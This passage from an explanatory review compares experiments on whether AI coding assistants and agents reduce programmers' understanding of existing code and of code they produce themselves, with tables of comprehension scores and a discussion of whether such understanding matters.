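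Both people with a high rating finished and both with a low rating failed, with or without ChatGPT. Among the six with a medium rating, two of the three who used ChatGPT finished, and none of the three who didn't use it did. Anderson and colleagues suggest that the assistant may have helped some people make up for gaps in their knowledge of the programming language and tools. That fits P7 and P10, the two who finished, who had a partial picture of the system and got the rest of what they needed from ChatGPT. But even if ChatGPT made no difference, a split this lopsided, in either direction, would occur by chance 40 percent of the time. P7 and P10 were also far more experienced than the other four people with a medium rating.

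The researchers rated understanding after the task, so the ratings cannot show whether understanding or a working feature came first. Understanding the system helps a programmer finish, but a programmer who gets the feature working has also seen every part of it run, which may improve their understanding.

### Three ways of relying on AI

Many of the same researchers ran a larger experiment on a similar application, reported in *Grasping AI Reliance in Program Comprehension and Coding* (Alakmeh, Anderson and colleagues, 2026). They first asked 21 students to build the registration feature. Eleven could use the free version of ChatGPT with GPT-4o, and ten could use only the web. All 21 were then asked to build a login feature, which required similar changes, without AI or the web. After each task, the students sketched the system and judged whether statements about the code were correct.

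Six of the 11 students with ChatGPT finished the registration feature, compared with four of the ten without it. On a scale from 0 to 1, comprehension averaged 0.59 with ChatGPT and 0.62 without. As in the Copilot experiment, this result does not rule out a sizable effect. The 95 percent confidence interval for the difference, calculated from the spread of the scores, runs from 0.26 lower with ChatGPT to 0.20 higher.

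Alakmeh and colleagues argue that the averages hide large differences between people. They went through each participant's recordings, code changes, chat logs, sketches and questionnaires, and sorted the participants into three personas:

- **Self-sufficient** developers could understand the system, plan the change and carry it out alone. They used AI, if they had it, to save time.
- **Understanding-gated** developers worked out how the system fitted together and made their own plan, but depended on AI for the details of writing and debugging the code.
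- **AI-steered** developers let the assistant decide what to do next and put its code where it told them to.

| Persona | People | Comprehension (0 to 1) | Finished registration | Finished login with no AI or web |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-sufficient | 3 | 0.73 | 3 | 3 |
| Understanding-gated | 10 | 0.76 | 3 | 0 |
| AI-steered | 8 | 0.36 | 4 | 0 |

Four of the five AI-steered developers who had ChatGPT finished the registration feature, and none of the three without it did. All four who finished then failed the login task. They seem to have expected to struggle, since AI-steered developers rated their confidence in making a similar change at 1.9 out of 5 after the first task.

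The table makes the personas look more predictive than they are, because the researchers used the outcomes to assign them. They counted a high-scoring sketch as a sign of strong understanding and getting lost in the code as a sign of being AI-steered, so the AI-steered group's low comprehension scores are unsurprising. Three members of that group had no AI during the experiment. The researchers inferred their reliance on it from signs such as frustration at working without it, but a weak programmer who rarely uses AI could show similar signs.

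The login task is better evidence because it required people to do something new. Three of the ten people who had finished registration also finished login: one of the six who had used ChatGPT and two of the four who had not. This difference could easily be due to chance. The test was also harder than ordinary work, where programmers can look up the syntax of a database call. Being unable to look things up probably hurt the understanding-gated developers most. They knew the system as well as the self-sufficient developers, but got stuck on details such as how the database library returns its results. A programmer can evidently understand an application well and still be unable to change it without help.

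### Code that people produced themselves

Programmers who write a function choose its names and structure, so they know things about it that a newcomer would have to learn by reading the code. A programmer who accepts a function from an assistant may never learn these things. Most experiments on this question use small programs, so their results are weak evidence of how well people know a large codebase they have just joined.

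In July 2026, Balepur and colleagues reported on 54 computer science students who built a version of tic-tac-toe on a five-by-five board, starting from web files that contained a blank board. Half used an agent that edited the files directly. The other half used a chatbot that could not see their code and gave only general advice and snippets of up to five lines, so they had to write or adapt the code themselves. Both tools ran on GPT-4.1. The researchers used the restricted chatbot instead of a group without AI because they doubted that students taking part online would obey a ban.

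Each student then answered 12 questions about the code they had just submitted, without being able to look at it. A language model wrote the questions for each student's program. The table gives the average share of correct answers.

| Type of question | Agent | Restricted chatbot | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which names and elements appear in your code? | 70% | 79% | 0.035 |
| Which of these two snippets is yours? | 59% | 96% | <0.001 |
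| What is this code for? | 63% | 86% | 0.004 |
| What would happen if this code changed? | 74% | 75% | 0.92 |

The gap between agent users and chatbot users was widest when students had to recognise their own code. Each of these questions showed two snippets that did the same thing, so knowing how the program worked didn't help, and guessing would have been right half the time. The agent users did little better than that. They also had more to remember, since their main file averaged 125 lines, compared with 83 for the chatbot users.

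The agent users were also worse at explaining what a piece of code was for, which does require understanding, but they were just as good at predicting the effect of a change. Balepur and colleagues suggest that the prediction questions may have been too easy, or that people who work with an agent still learn how their website behaves. The second explanation would fit the chat logs in *Programming by Chat*, where most of the developers' questions about their projects were about behaviour.

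Among students who used an agent, the accuracy of the finished website was a poor measure of skill. Those who had done badly on an initial web programming quiz built websites as accurate as those of students who had done well, but they scored lower on questions about their code.

### Extending the code later

Balepur and colleagues then gave everyone 20 minutes and the restricted chatbot to add a new way to win, colours for the symbols and a reset button to their own game. Agent users did about as well as the others. The researchers think two effects cancelled out. Agent users started from more complete code, which made it easier to extend, but they understood it less well, which made it harder.

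To estimate the size of each effect, they used a mediation model, which splits the total difference between the groups into parts that run through other measurements. The part that runs through comprehension, for instance, is the agent's effect on comprehension multiplied by the effect of comprehension on the extension score. On a scale from 0 to 1, the parts add up as follows:

0.038 (total) = 0.177 (better starting code) − 0.204 (lower comprehension) + 0.065 (everything else)

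The better starting code added about 18 percentage points, and the lower comprehension subtracted about 20. Neither the total nor "everything else" differs significantly from zero.

The model depends on an assumption that the experiment could not test, because the researchers randomly assigned students to a tool but not to a level of comprehension. If able students both understand their code better and extend it better, the model's estimate of the effect of comprehension will include some of the effect of ability. The researchers adjusted for ability with their 12-question quiz on web programming, which can only have measured part of it. The estimated 20-point loss is therefore probably too large, although it would be surprising if understanding a program did not help people extend it.

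### Finding planted errors

Programmers often need to understand their code when it breaks. In *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development*, Oertel, Klünder and Hebig (2026) tested this understanding with 35 students, academics and professional developers. Each participant wrote one short Java method alone, using the web if they wanted. They produced another with a chat assistant running Qwen3-32B, an open-weight model. For a third method, they read only the task description.

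The researchers did not mention that a test of understanding would follow, so that nobody would study the code more than usual. They then planted errors in all three methods, for example by changing a number by one or reversing a condition, and asked participants to find them.

| | Wrote it alone | Used the assistant | Had not seen it before |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors found | 88.5% | 80.0% | 66.9% |
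| Average time before submitting an answer | 2 min 3 s | 2 min 33 s | 4 min 8 s |
| Estimated time per error found | 33 s | 42 s | 87 s |

The time per error is an estimate from a model that adjusts for the task, the order and the participants' experience. The difference between code that people wrote alone and code they produced with the assistant is barely significant (p = 0.043). The difference between assisted and unfamiliar code is much larger and more certain, so people learn a good deal from prompting an assistant and from judging and integrating its code.

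Writing the method took an average of 24 minutes and 41 seconds alone and 14 minutes and 31 seconds with the assistant. Participants therefore saved about ten minutes by using the assistant, but they spent an extra half minute looking for errors and missed about one more error for every three methods they checked. Whether the time saved is worth it depends on what the missed error would do. In a method that computes a customer's invoice, one missed error could easily take more than ten minutes to deal with.

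These methods were short enough to read in a couple of minutes. The disadvantage would probably be greater in a larger program, where someone who doesn't remember writing the code also has to find it. Several participants expected this too, and one said they understood both kinds of code about equally well only because the task was small.

Participants who kept more of the assistant's code and copied more of the task description into their prompts also took longer to find the errors. This association has the same weakness as the one between verification loops and comprehension in the Copilot experiment, because participants chose how to use the assistant. One of them described checking a generated solution this way: "tests pass, zap, done. That's a problem for my future self."

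### Answering questions with the code on the screen

In *More Code, Less Understanding?* (2026), Martin-Lopez, Tufano and colleagues measured code ownership, their term for a developer's ability to explain the code they have just implemented. Their 69 participants were students, researchers and 14 professional developers. Each participant had 75 minutes for each of two programming tasks, one with any AI tools they liked and one without AI, and the researchers varied the order. One task was to write a program from scratch, and the other was to extend an existing program, such as a 113-line version of Snake.

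Participants then had 20 minutes to answer up to nine questions, written by OpenAI's o1 model, about the code they had just added. They could look at the code but not use any other help. Some questions were about where the code did something, and others were about its logic or why the participant had chosen an approach.

The median participant completed 84 percent of the task with AI and 35 percent without it. The median share of correct answers was 87.5 percent with AI and 100 percent without it. Participants had between seven and eight valid questions on average, so the 12.5-point gap is about one more wrong answer with AI.

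This loss is real but small given how much more the participants had built. Someone who correctly answers every question about a third of the program does not necessarily know more than someone who correctly answers seven out of eight about most of it. The researchers had to exclude eight people who had written too little code for the model to generate questions about. They were probably among the weakest programmers, so the results may not hold for beginners, who might depend on AI the most.

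### Learning, and the next programmer

A programmer may forget a particular program but keep skills that are useful in the next one. Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin studied how AI affects such skills in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026), an experiment in which 52 developers learned an unfamiliar Python library, some with AI assistance and some without. According to Oertel and colleagues, those with AI assistance scored lower on a later quiz, especially if they had the AI write code for them. Qiao and colleagues add that the gap was largest on questions about debugging.

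A library comes with documentation and works the same way in every project, so developers can use what they learn about it elsewhere, while much of what they learn about a codebase applies only to that codebase. A newcomer usually has to learn both, as participants in the registration study did when they came across a database library they had never used. Debugging is the skill they will need most when an assistant's code fails.

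In *Echoes of AI* (2025), Borg, Hewett and colleagues studied how easily other developers could maintain code written with AI. Nearly all of the 151 participants were professional developers. Some added a feature to a Java web application, with or without AI, and others then extended these solutions without AI. The second group was slightly faster when the original solution had been written with AI, but neither this difference nor the overall difference in code quality was significant.

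Code written with AI does not seem to be harder for a stranger to change, at least in an application of this kind. This does not contradict the experiments on people's own code, because a stranger has to start from the code either way, and the author's understanding matters only if the stranger needs to ask them a question. Over longer periods, the code itself may get worse. Qiao and colleagues cite a 2025 analysis by He, Miller and colleagues, which found that software projects that adopted an AI coding tool moved faster only for the first two months, but their code remained more complex.

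### What the different tests measure

In all five experiments with a numerical comparison, people scored lower when they had more help from AI, though the differences ranged from negligible to large.

| Experiment | Test | Less AI | More AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qiao and colleagues | Quiz on an existing application | 52% | 48% |
| Alakmeh and colleagues | Sketch and quiz on an existing application | 62% | 59% |
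| Balepur and colleagues | Quiz on their own code, from memory | 84% | 67% |
| Oertel and colleagues | Errors found in their own code | 88.5% | 80% |
| Martin-Lopez and colleagues | Questions on their own code, with the code visible | 100% (median) | 87.5% (median) |

The figures for the tic-tac-toe game are averages across the four types of question. Scores in different rows are not comparable because the tests differ in difficulty.

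The evidence is not strong enough to conclude that AI reduces people's understanding of their own code but not of existing code. The confidence interval for the registration and login experiment includes a loss of 17 percentage points, the same as in the tic-tac-toe game. The experiments on existing code may have been too small to detect such a loss.

The loss is probably also smaller in existing code, because everyone who joins a project has to read other people's code, with or without an assistant. In the Copilot experiment, students added about 80 lines to an application of 3,818, and the quiz was mostly about the original code. An assistant that writes those 80 lines saves them little reading unless it also finds where the lines belong. Coding agents do find the right place, so the loss could be larger with them than with the chat assistants and early Copilot used in these experiments.

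The tests partly measure memory. In the experiment with planted errors, participants said they spotted errors because they remembered the original code in 59 percent of the cases they found in code written alone, and 34 percent of those they found in code produced with the assistant. In the tic-tac-toe game, the widest gap was in recognising one's own snippets. Memory helps programmers go straight to the right function without searching. But it fades, and all these researchers tested people within the same session. Programmers who wrote their code by hand may lose some of their advantage after a few months, when they are also more likely to need it. Or the advantage may last, because what they worked out while writing is easier to recover. An experiment that brought people back to their code after a month or two could show which happens.

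A sketch measures whether a person knows how the parts of a system connect. The understanding-gated developers had good sketches but could not finish the login feature. A programmer with a poor sketch can still add a working feature if an assistant supplies the connections. A single comprehension score does not show these differences, and an assistant may well affect some kinds of understanding and not others.

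People seem to have some idea of how well they understand their code. In the tic-tac-toe experiment, students who said they understood their code tended to score higher on the questions. In the experiment with planted errors, programmers found errors about 20 percent faster for each extra point they gave their own understanding on a five-point scale. In METR's first trial, programmers were much worse at judging how much time AI had saved them. But 18 of the 33 participants who rated their understanding gave the same score to the code they had written alone and the code they had produced with the assistant, so they could easily overlook a small loss of understanding.

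### Whether it matters if AI stays available

Alakmeh and colleagues acknowledge the objection that comprehension may not matter if the tasks get done. One student in the tic-tac-toe experiment asked, "What's the point of learning all this" when AI could build it.

The objection has some force against these experiments in particular. In all of them, the researchers took away AI, or restricted it to general advice, before testing what people could do. A programmer at work would normally still have the assistant, which could explain a forgotten function, search for an error or add the login feature. If the agent users in the tic-tac-toe experiment had kept their agent, they would probably have finished the extension easily. Programmers have also given up understanding before. Few read the machine code a compiler produces from their programs, and hardly anyone considers this a problem.

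The comparison with compilers is only partly right. A compiler translates a precise program according to fixed rules, whereas a request in English leaves many choices to the assistant. Someone has to notice when it chooses wrongly, and running the program may not reveal the mistake, as with the unhashed passwords in the registration study. A better assistant would hash the passwords without being told. But it can't always infer what the people who run a particular system want, and a programmer who doesn't know what the system does may not think to include those requirements in the request.

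Balepur and colleagues give several other reasons to care. Programmers may have to work during an outage or on confidential projects where they can't use AI. They also have to explain their work to other people and be able to stop an agent from making a catastrophic mistake, such as deleting a database. The researchers accept that this may not matter for a personal website built for fun.

Alakmeh and colleagues worry most about junior developers. Newcomers who let AI direct their work may look productive on simple first tasks, then fall behind on harder ones because they have not learned to understand and plan. The researchers call this the "Junior Developer AI Fallacy" and warn managers against concluding that they need fewer juniors, since some juniors would go on to become the senior developers who handle the hardest work. They present this as a hypothesis. Their participants worked for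 only a single session, so the study can't show how developers' skills change over years.

The argument also depends on assistants getting worse as tasks become more complex. That was a fair description of assistants at the time of the experiment, but it is less true of current agents. If agents keep improving faster than tasks get harder, juniors who rely on them may not fall behind, but they would be responsible for larger pieces of work that they can't judge.

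In interviews, eleven participants in the experiment with planted errors were more comfortable giving AI work that was simple, not critical or easy to check, and were more willing to accept a weaker understanding of the result. Seven avoided using AI to write code when they were learning something new or working on a hobby project, because they wanted to stay in control or understand the code properly. This seems sensible, but it requires programmers to know in advance which code they will need to understand, and Oertel and colleagues point out that this is not always obvious. A quick script can end up in a company's billing system when its author no longer understands it, or may never have understood it.
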